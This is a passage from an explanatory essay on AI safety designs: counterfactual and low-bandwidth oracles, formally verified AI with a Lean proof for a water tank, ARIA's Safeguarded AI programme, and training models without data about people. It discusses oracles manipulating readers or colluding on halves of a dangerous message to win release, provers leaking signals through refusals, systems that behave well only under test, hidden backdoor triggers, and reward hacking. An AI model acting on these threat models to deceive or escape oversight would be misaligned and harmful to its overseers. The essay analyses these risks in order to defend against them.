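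Their *counterfactual oracle* answers as though nobody will ever read what it says. Occasionally, at random, an erasure event occurs. People then never see the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before people read the answer. Its reward is:

R = I × S(F, o)

Here F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The score S can be −(F − o)², so the penalty is the square of the error. If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the expected penalty is 4 for an answer of 6 and 8 for an answer of 4 or 8. The oracle therefore does best by giving the average value it expects F to have if nobody reads its answer. It would gain nothing by manipulating readers, because nobody reads its answer in the cases where it can receive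 a reward.

This also avoids self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned fixed amounts from 25 down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of its fixed amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a fixed profit of 6 would therefore earn 7.8 if the network predicted 6. An oracle trained to be accurate about the published result would predict 10.5, because publishing that number would make it true (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5). The network learned to predict the fixed profits, and its error fell to zero in the cases where nobody saw the prediction. Its error on published predictions did not fall to zero, because it had not learned to predict the effect of publishing them.

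The design can answer only questions that the automatic system can later score. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. They must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

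Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose from a short list of answers that people believe are safe, such as yes and no, or a list of companies. Its reward must depend only on its next answer, because otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

Several low-bandwidth oracles working on one question can create the same danger. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half before running the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain if reading it led people to release them.

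The theorem-proving oracle sends out as little information as the strictest low-bandwidth oracle, but people can put more trust in its positive answers. A low-bandwidth oracle that names the best stock to buy is rewarded only after people have acted, and its answer may itself raise the price. Whether a statement has a proof does not depend on who hears the answer, and the checker verifies the proof before anyone acts. Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs also assume that the oracle is trying to maximise the reward its makers defined, whereas a 1 from a proof checker shows that the statement has a proof, whatever the prover's goals are. A 0 may mean only that the prover withheld a proof, so a prover that answers many questions can still send a message through its pattern of refusals, much as the two oracles combine their halves of a message.

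## AI for formal methods: using automated provers to build verified systems

The theorem-proving oracle only shows that a statement has a proof. AI for formal methods applies the same kind of check to usable products such as programs, chip designs and controllers (programs that steer physical processes). If the proof passes, people can rely on a product for the properties in its specification, regardless of who made the product.

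For example, a company may depend on an old program written in C, where programmers easily make memory errors that attackers can exploit. Rust, a newer language, rules out many of those errors. A language model could translate the program into Rust and prove that the new version gives the same results as the old one for every permitted input. The company could then switch without comparing the two line by line.

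Verifying software by hand takes experts years, according to the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz. Several companies are building AI systems that they hope will do it in hours or days. If they succeed, progress in automated mathematics would also make ordinary software safer.

### Specification, world model and verifier

The translation example comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). Its 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. The paper sets out the guaranteed safe approach, which uses a specification, a world model and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

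They add that the specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. They also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where it is uncertain, to overestimate the range of possible outcomes.

The guarantee can be a formal proof that the system never breaks the specification, or a proven upper limit on the chance that it will, such as one in a million per year. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

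Without a world model, people can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. They could prove that a drug pump never commands more than 10 millilitres an hour, but not that the dose is safe, because that depends on the patient's body.

Where people's behaviour matters, the model can list what they might do without predicting which of those things they will do. A model for a driverless car, for example, can allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to three metres per second, and the proof must then cover every such movement.

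Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would give if people got it to work:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned causal model, tested against models by scientists | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | A standard set of tests |
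| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | Formal logic, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI systems wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
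| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every situation | The same sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a given time |
| 9 | | | A proven limit on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

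Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at Level 8 or above for strong guarantees. They consider Level 9 enough when the evidence is a formal proof, since people then need to understand only the checker. A system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

Engineers already routinely write specifications for many controllers. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who follows it. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts sometimes helps. For example, engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit anything, even though nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

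### A water tank

A small example shows how the components fit together. A town's water tank has level h. At each step a pump adds an amount u, which is either 0 or 6, and the town draws off an amount d, which can be anything from 2 to 5. The level at the next step is:

h' = h + u − d

An AI system proposes a controller for filling the tank. It sets the control input u to 6 when the level h is below 50, and to 0 otherwise. The town wants a level that starts between 45 and 54 to stay in that range.

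To prove this, take any level from 45 to 54 and any draw-off from 2 to 5.

- If h is below 50, the pump adds 6 and the town takes between 2 and 5, so the level rises by between 1 and 4. It started at 45 or more, so it is now at least 46. It started below 50, so it is now below 54.
- If h is 50 or more, the pump stays off and the level falls by between 2 and 5. It started at 50 or more, so it is now at least 45. It started at 54 or less, so it is now at most 52.

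Either way the new level is between 45 and 54. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the level never leaves the range. A property that stays true after every step is called an *invariant*.

| Line | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| h' = h + u − d | World model |
| The pump adds 0 or 6, and the town draws between 2 and 5 | World model |
| A level that starts between 45 and 54 stays there | Specification |
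| Fill when h is below 50 | The controller, which is the product under test |
| The two cases, and the step from one moment to all later ones | The proof, which the verifier supplies and checks |

The argument for a single step looks like this in Lean, for whole-number levels:

```
theorem tank_step (h u d : Int)
    (start : 45 ≤ h ∧ h ≤ 54)
    (draw : 2 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 5)
    (rule : (h < 50 ∧ u = 6) ∨ (50 ≤ h ∧ u = 0)) :
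    45 ≤ h + u - d ∧ h + u - d ≤ 54 := by
  omega
```

The sign `∧` means "and", and `∨` means "or". The line marked `draw` is part of the world model, `rule` is the controller, and the line before `omega` is what the town wants to be true after the step. `omega` is a tactic that solves this kind of whole-number arithmetic. Another short theorem would extend the result from one step to all steps.

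If the AI system had written 49 instead of 50, only one of the 40 combinations of 10 whole-number levels and 4 whole-number draw-offs would fail. At level 49 the pump would stay off, and a draw-off of 5 would leave the tank at 44. If the town draws 5 only when firefighters open a hydrant, testers could watch the tank for months without seeing a failure. Lean would reject the theorem immediately because it would be false.

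### Why testing is not enough

Somebody could test all 40 combinations for the tank, but testing every combination is impossible for a system with many sensors. Ten sensors with 1,000 possible readings each give 10³⁰ combinations, and a chatbot has far more possible inputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing finds real faults, but they argue that a clean result gives little assurance. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find, like the factors of RSA-2048.

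Testing can estimate a system's failure rate, but the estimate holds only under the test conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a driverless car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is generous, because a car that fails on average once per million miles has a 37% chance of passing the same test. They also point out that conditions can change, since other drivers may start to cut in front of the car if they learn that it always gives way.

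Dalrymple and colleagues add that tests may miss a deceptive system that behaves well only during testing. A proof that covers every input avoids this problem because it holds whether or not the system is being tested.

They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. As engineers came to understand the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Better materials presumably helped too, but nobody would now certify a bridge by load tests alone.

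A proof depends on assumptions, most of which are in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model lets people examine those beliefs. People can also include their uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proven property will hold for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the model of the tank advances in one-hour steps. If the chance of error is one in 10,000 per step, the proof guarantees only a 42% chance that the level will stay in range for a year. If the chance of error is one in a million, it guarantees a 99% chance.

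They also want a monitor to check for signs that the model is wrong. If the town ever drew off 7, the monitor would detect that this was outside the assumed range and hand over to a simpler backup controller. They would combine testing, monitoring and proof, using less demanding methods where proof is not yet feasible.

### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a stronger claim in 2023, in *Provably safe systems*, calling provable safety "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). In their view, an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so people could set precise limits on its actions and leave its reasoning alone. Even a system that nobody understood could be made to prove that each action it recommended was safe.

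Because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware, Tegmark and Omohundro would start by proving properties of the hardware. Sensors, memory and processors would each come with a proof based on physics and a way to reveal tampering. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems, whose proofs would rely on the proofs of the parts. Where possible, they would also replace neural networks with ordinary software. An AI system could write that software directly, or researchers could use interpretability tools to extract what a network had learned and turn it into code they could verify.

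Their more modest targets include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. They also suggest AI chips that work only in an approved place or for a limited time, or that people can switch off remotely. These need only simple specifications, and each would be useful even if the larger plan failed.

The strength of the word "only" depends on what "guarantees" means. If a guarantee means a mathematical proof, the claim is close to true by definition, and it doesn't show that an AGI without a proof would be unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world in which AGI turns out to be safe from one in which people can be extremely confident that it is, and they offer the second. A year later, they joined Dalrymple and colleagues in making a weaker claim, that the group's approach might be necessary and might not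 be the only route to a quantitative guarantee. The group suggested, for example, that researchers might extract an understandable decision rule from a trained network and prove it safe without building a separate world model.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple (known as davidad) was already trying to put these ideas into practice when the 2024 paper appeared. He directed Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund ambitious research.

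The original plan, which Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, laid out, centred on a "gatekeeper". This was an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of what another, autonomous system might do, and keep that system within agreed limits. Developers would build it by adapting frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, for three jobs:

- helping experts write a world model and a specification
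- searching for proofs
- retraining a powerful model into a neural network that was easier to verify

Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections he expected from sceptics. The first was doubt that anyone could formally specify what safety means in the real world, so one part would build a language and software to do it. The second was doubt that a verified AI system could compete with an ordinary one, so a machine-learning part would train a verified system that outperformed existing controllers. The third was doubt that anyone would use such systems, so an applications part would use them in areas such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

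He hoped that success would change how rival companies and countries behaved. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, he estimated that rivals could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside verified systems if the work took less than about 15 years and the verified systems earned more than about 5% of what unrestricted AI would earn in the meantime. These figures came from assumptions he made for the model, and he had no data on how rivals would respond.

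The machine-learning part was to go to a single non-profit. ARIA set aside £18m for it and asked for strong governance and security, according to the *Safeguarded AI* funding pages. Up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals. The grants listing Funds for Companies put the budget for applications at £5.4m for a first phase and £8.4m for a second. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were working on applications.

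In November 2025, ARIA stopped the selection for the machine-learning part. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected by then. He now thought that general models would soon have many of the abilities the £18m was meant to develop, and that he would probably have selected no team. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the selection immediately.

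ARIA put the effort into a wider toolkit for modelling and verification that any AI system could use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires and now often use the internet, which leaves them open to attack.

He also expected the toolkit to help train AI systems. A system that learns to write code by passing tests may learn to "reward hack", or get the score without doing the job, for instance by memorising the expected answers. A kernel is much harder to exploit this way, because the proof has to cover every case. ARIA planned to publish the tools openly so that frontier laboratories could train on them.

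ARIA next changed the applications part of *Safeguarded AI*, announcing on the programme page that the second phase would not go ahead, although existing projects would finish. ARIA had wanted to show that developers could offer AI in a form much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed developers might keep the most dangerous models from the public, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved wrong. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director.

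Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, dates from May 2026. She moved the £18m into the toolkit. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient to attack. The programme now has a tooling part and an applications part, and will end in late 2027.

Much of the tooling is for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. One planned database would accept a new theorem only along with its proof, so that agents could build on each other's results without checking them again. Ammann also wants the tools to handle certificates, mathematical objects that, like proofs, are hard to find but easy to check. In the tank example, the range from 45 to 54 is the certificate. Somebody has to think of it, but checking it then takes two short cases. For a neural network controlling a power grid, an AI system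 would search for the certificate.

The applications part now begins with cybersecurity, partly because of an earlier success. Researchers in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, built formally verified components, including the operating system kernel seL4. These withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. But the work needed to prove such software correct rose steeply with its size, and Ammann hopes AI can change that. According to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, a £20m call will give three to six teams about £2.5m to £3.5m each to build verified security products. Other teams will try to break those products.

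The change of course altered the safety claim as well as the budget. A gatekeeper would have limited what a powerful AI system could do, whereas a verified firewall protects a power station from attackers, including those who use AI, without limiting the AI system that wrote it.

### Companies and laboratories

Investors have also become interested in verification, mostly through Lean. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reported in March that Axiom, a company of about 20 people, had raised $200m at a valuation of $1.6bn. Its prover had earned a perfect score on the Putnam exam, a hard mathematics competition for university students. Axiom said the system then scored well on a test of code verification, although it had learned from mathematical proofs.

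In October, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) covered the launch of another company, &Truth. Its co-founder Clark Barrett co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with 16 others. Interest has also spread beyond California. *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) described a London company whose tool, Alan, searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

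Inc. Russia reported that a researcher and her colleagues used AI to verify the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day, for less than $500. A similar project had earlier taken three specialists five months.

In the largest result, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

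RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") described how Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call a library, would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked the proofs. They covered the compiled machine code, so nobody had to trust the compiler to translate the source code correctly.

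The work also uncovered errors that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer is unlikely to try such an input. According to Anthropic, the guarantee covers only specific properties of programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system.

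Anthropic's FlashProve addresses the problem that a customer who sends a question to an AI company cannot tell which model answered it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explained that the tool produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Its developers used Lean to prove that the method is sound. Checking a reply of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) takes about 17 seconds. Producing replies with proofs took about 72 times as much computing per processor as running the model normally. The developers also warned that their paper, the Lean version and the code that runs might not match exactly.

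Another of Anthropic's tests measured how much a stated specification helps Claude find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) described 21 known errors in which software broke a rule it was supposed to follow. In one method, Claude attempted an informal proof that the code was correct, without a proof assistant, and looked for places where the argument failed. It found 8 of the errors from the source code alone and all 21 when researchers also told it which invariant the code should preserve. With the same added information, ordinary code review by the same model improved from 11 to 20.

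Claude may have remembered some of the older errors from its training data, but that alone would not explain the improvement, since the same model took both versions of the test. A larger caveat is that the researchers supplied the rule each error broke, whereas someone writing a specification for new software does not know which rules will matter.

That difficulty is one reason Metz gives for code being harder to verify than mathematics. Mathematicians settled their rules long ago, while someone has to specify how each application should behave. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warned that developers may feel falsely secure if AI writes their specifications too.

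### An AI system that may know about people

Unlike STEM AI and the strict oracle, AI for formal methods lets people trust the product even if the system that made it knows about people and can reach them. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their approach does not require a particular way of building or containing the AI system. Claude, for example, was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and Rocq still checked the 180 million lines of proofs it wrote.

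In the transit example, the system could exploit reviewers' preferences, but a kernel checks only whether a proof is valid. If the tank's controller fills at 49, knowing about the town council won't help the system get a proof accepted. The world model represents the town's residents only as a draw-off between 2 and 5, so the proof doesn't depend on their psychology.

People still have to judge the specification and the world model. If a system that understands people helps write them, it can try to make a bad specification look good, which brings back the problem Kumar and Garrabrant described. Ammann sees the concentration of trust in these two parts as a reason to build tools that show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples. She also says AI agents should be able to do much of the work without being trusted blindly, though how much they can do still depends on how reliable and well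 aligned they are.

The check also covers only the finished software. A capable system might do harm while writing it, for example by breaking into other computers, and a valid proof would not rule that out. Developers would need some other way to contain the system.

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to take over the expert work of verification, and one of their suggestions comes close to STEM AI. They propose a prover that interacts only with a proof assistant and learns only from mathematics and computer science. They see this as a way to make the prover itself less dangerous, because it would know little about the outside world and have less opportunity to seek power.

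## Can a system be good at science without learning about people?

STEM AI and the prover that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest are not much use unless a system with such restricted training can become good at its work, and researchers disagree about whether it can. The AI systems that are now best at mathematics were trained on enormous amounts of ordinary human writing, but nobody has shown that this was necessary.

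### Garrabrant and Shah

Garrabrant and Shah, who was by then at DeepMind, debated this question in a conversation published in August 2021. Garrabrant thought it plausible that an AI system could do superhuman work in science and engineering without modelling humans. He did not call it likely, but thought the chance was large enough to deserve a lot of attention. A program can master Go by playing against itself, and he suggested that something similar might work for mathematics. He expected physics to be harder, since the system would need a good simulator to practise on.

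Shah agreed that training a system without human writing works for some tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold does. But he would probably bet against using this approach to train a system to reason well about science in general. Human writing lets a system copy the ways people have found to reason, such as splitting a problem into parts or trying a simple case first. Without it, the system must discover them through long trial and error, which Shah compared to evolution. Garrabrant doubted that human decision-making had so much to teach, since researchers also have theories of how an ideal reasoner would decide. Shah disagreed, though he said he wouldn't bet confidently either way.

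They also discussed how people would train the system. A physics system can learn from results alone, for example by predicting a measurement and then seeing how far off it was. If people also grade its reasoning, it learns what they consider good reasoning. Shah began by arguing that a system's knowledge of people depends mostly on its task and very little on the source of its feedback. By the end he accepted that, for physics, grading the reasoning might give the system ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made up that number. For sales or marketing he guessed an increase of about 1%, because those tasks are already about people.

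Garrabrant and Shah both thought the human-free approach would probably fail. Garrabrant wanted to pursue it anyway because he was pessimistic about the alternatives. Shah thought that a plan in which people guide a system's reasoning was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

### Traces of people in abstract problems

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that a puzzle carries traces of its setter. These traces are stronger if the setter adapted the task from some human concern. A school exercise about dividing 12 apples between two children teaches division, but it also suggests that children like apples and expect equal shares. Scientific writing contains evidence about people too. A physicist, for example, explains at length what other physicists will doubt and skips what they will accept.

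Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that some human ways of thinking may be worth copying into an AI system but could carry a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

A model can learn something about a subject from small traces of it in the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that researchers got some basic French out of the early language model GPT-2, although it was trained on English documents that only occasionally contained a French phrase.

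Real collections of mathematical text contain whole pages on other subjects. *MathCoder2* (2024) found pages about politics, web development and software testing in OpenWebMath, a large collection of supposedly mathematical web pages. Removing such pages had no obvious effect on how well models learned mathematics. This is mildly encouraging for STEM AI, because it suggests that developers can clean up a mathematical collection with little loss in mathematical ability. But the project added mathematical training to existing language models, so it did not test whether a model can do without general text altogether.

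Cleaning also has to be very thorough. Suppose a company collects 500 billion tokens of scientific text and only one token in a thousand comes from a passage about people's beliefs, wishes or behaviour. That is still 500 million tokens, about as much text as 5,000 novels.

### What mathematical systems had read before they proved anything

Existing systems range from ones that began with nothing but axioms to ones that began with much of the internet.

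Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built a system at the pure end of the range. Their language model, Minimo, had read nothing, and its internal settings were random. They gave it only the axioms of a subject, which was either propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. It then repeated a cycle five times:

1. It made up 200 statements, under rules that allowed only well-formed ones.
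2. It searched for a proof of each.
3. It trained on what it had found, aiming next for statements that were hard for it but still provable.

At first Minimo could prove only 10 to 20% of its own statements, because many were false or too hard. The researchers found a way for it to learn from failed searches too. For example, a failed search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may produce a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, which Minimo could train on. Without this method, its statements stopped getting harder.

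In arithmetic, the average proof grew from 2.4 steps to 3.4, and the longest from 4 steps to 7. Minimo also got better at human-written theorems it had never seen, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction.

This is far from research. Minimo could not reuse theorems it had proved, so every proof started from the axioms. Its statements became longer but not much more interesting. For example, the group theory statement with the longest proof in the last cycle amounted to multiplying by 1 several times.

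Poesia and colleagues see choosing what to prove as the main difference between mathematics and a game such as chess. The rules of chess fix the starting position and determine who wins, but the rules of logic do not determine which theorems are worth proving, so human mathematicians decide that themselves. A system meant to prove theorems people care about must somehow learn what they care about, which makes it harder to keep people out of its training. Axiom, the company whose prover got a perfect score on the Putnam exam, at first relied on one of its own Lean experts to give its AI agents a human sense of taste, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

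AlphaGeometry, also from 2024, was much more capable within a narrower field. As Poesia and colleagues describe it, its training data came from the axioms of geometry and a program that works out everything that follows from a given set of facts. This produced hundreds of millions of problems with solutions, and the trained system was very good at olympiad geometry. The method relied on this program, and most of science has nothing comparable. TacticZero and rlCoP also learned without human proofs, but they practised on problems that people had written.

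Formal proofs were scarce, so developers built most provers by taking a model already trained on larger collections of human text and training it further in mathematics. Poesia and colleagues reported in 2024 that a leading collection, drawn from the libraries of five proof assistants, held about 500 megabytes of formal proofs, compared with terabytes of Python code.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes an early example, Google's Minerva. It began as a general language model and was then trained further on 38.5 billion tokens, 95% from mathematical web pages and scientific papers and 5% from general text. *Llemma* (2023) describes two smaller models trained in a similar way, on data that included formal mathematics and code.

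The model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) began as a model for writing code and then read another 500 billion tokens:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| A mathematical collection assembled for the project | 56% |
| General code from GitHub | 20% |
| Scientific preprints | 10% |
| Code related to mathematics | 4% |
| Ordinary web pages in English and Chinese | 10% |

The ordinary web pages alone come to 50 billion tokens, about half a million novels' worth. The mixture was still far more mathematical than a general model's, and the model outperformed the largest version of Minerva, which was 77 times its size, on competition problems. Well-chosen mathematical text can evidently make up for a large difference in size, at least in a model that has also been trained on general text.

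AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind prover described in *Nature* in 2025, likewise started from a model pretrained on code and mathematics. Its training data was more narrowly technical than Minerva's, but code and mathematical writing still contain plenty of traces of the people who wrote them.

### The success of general models

General models have since produced the leading results. The research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem dates from the same month.

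In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI says Lean versions exist for 300 of the remaining 719 main results.

Some groups still prefer specialised models. The Indian Express reported that eight Chinese institutions had formed an alliance that hopes to bring together more than 1,000 scientists to work on AI for mathematics. Axiom trains its own mathematical models, and its chief executive, Carina Hong, told Mehta that most other verification startups have not done so. In November, Axiom announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Specialised models can still have broad knowledge, though. Llemma and DeepSeekMath both began with a model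 that had already learned from a much broader range of text or code.

The systems compare as follows:

| System | What it had read before it proved anything | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Minimo (2024) | Nothing except the axioms | Short textbook theorems |
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | Synthetic geometry problems | Olympiad geometry |
| AlphaProof (2025) | Code and mathematics | Olympiad-level formal proofs |
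| DeepSeekMath (2024) | Code, then mostly mathematics with some general text | Competition problems |
| Minerva (2022) | General text, then mostly mathematics | Competition problems |
| Claude and GPT-6 Astra (2026) | General text on a vast scale, including science and code | A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Claude) and nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 (Astra) |

Performance mostly rises with the amount of human writing a system has read, and even ARIA stopped looking for a specialist team once it saw how quickly general models were improving. Both facts seem to support Shah, but general models have also had far more money and computing power. Nobody has spent a comparable sum on a model that reads only science, so we can't separate the effect of reading about people from the effect of scale.

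General text might also help for reasons that have little to do with people. For example, a model needs good English to follow a research paper, and it could learn much of it from manuals and from encyclopaedia articles about rocks.

The shortage of formal proofs is also easing. Assuming 40 characters a line, the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof come to about 520 megabytes, roughly as much as the whole collection that Poesia and colleagues described in 2024. A developer could now assemble a much larger set of purely formal training data than AlphaProof's builders could. But much of it would come from models trained on text about people, and people would have chosen the theorems.

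### Removing one subject

Other evidence comes from training models on general text with one subject removed. Two such experiments show that this can work very well when the subject is a well-defined body of facts.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from training data. They used facts such as how viruses spread between animals as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

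On the standard multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, while guessing among the four options would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge or common sense.

Further training also did not easily undo the ignorance. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing subject with up to about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still not a very large amount. It is less than a thousandth of the text the models were originally trained on.

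But the filtered models could still use the missing facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the models answered them well when given the relevant summary. A further technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, prevented the models from using the supplied facts, but it failed when an attacker also gave the model extra training on the topic.

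Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, using a finer method that filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. For example, such a filter can delete the words "insert the catheter" from an article and keep the rest. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

They measured the loss of medical ability by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match their largest filtered model, it would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing power that model had used, or about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents instead. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one generated the statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The models did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

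The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a large system that doesn't know about people. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through the filter or from a handful it is shown later.

### From medicine to people

Knowledge of people is a much harder target than medicine or virology, for several reasons.

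O'Brien and colleagues dropped 8% of their documents and still got a good general model, but a filter that removed people would have to drop far more. People appear in almost every news story, novel, email and online argument, so little general text would be left. A developer would have to build a collection from scientific text instead, and the model would miss whatever else general text teaches.

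Knowledge of people is also hard to separate from science. The biology scores of Rathi and Radford's models fell a little because biology is close to medicine. Knowledge of people borders on neuroscience, medicine, statistics and any engineering that has users. A system without any of these could not help cure diseases, which was one of Hubinger's main hopes for STEM AI.

Another reason for caution is that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer in earlier studies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training data, but works less well for general tendencies, which a model can pick up without any particular fact. Some knowledge of people is precise, such as which figures a certain reviewer always checks. But much of what a manipulator needs is general, such as people's trust in confident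 answers. A system could infer that from many kinds of text, possibly including scientific papers.

Filtering out a subject may not stop a system from recognising it either. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as unfiltered models, although they knew little about what the medical words meant. A STEM AI might similarly notice that part of a question was about a person and look for more information.

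The open-book result may matter most, because a useful system has to receive questions, and questions can contain information about people. An engineer who asks for a transport network will probably describe the passengers and may attach a survey of their complaints. If the system can learn from what it reads while answering, its training data do not fully determine what it knows about people. A STEM-only model might be worse at using such material than O'Brien's models, which had learned ordinary English and common sense from general text, but nobody seems to have tested this.

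### An experiment that would settle the question

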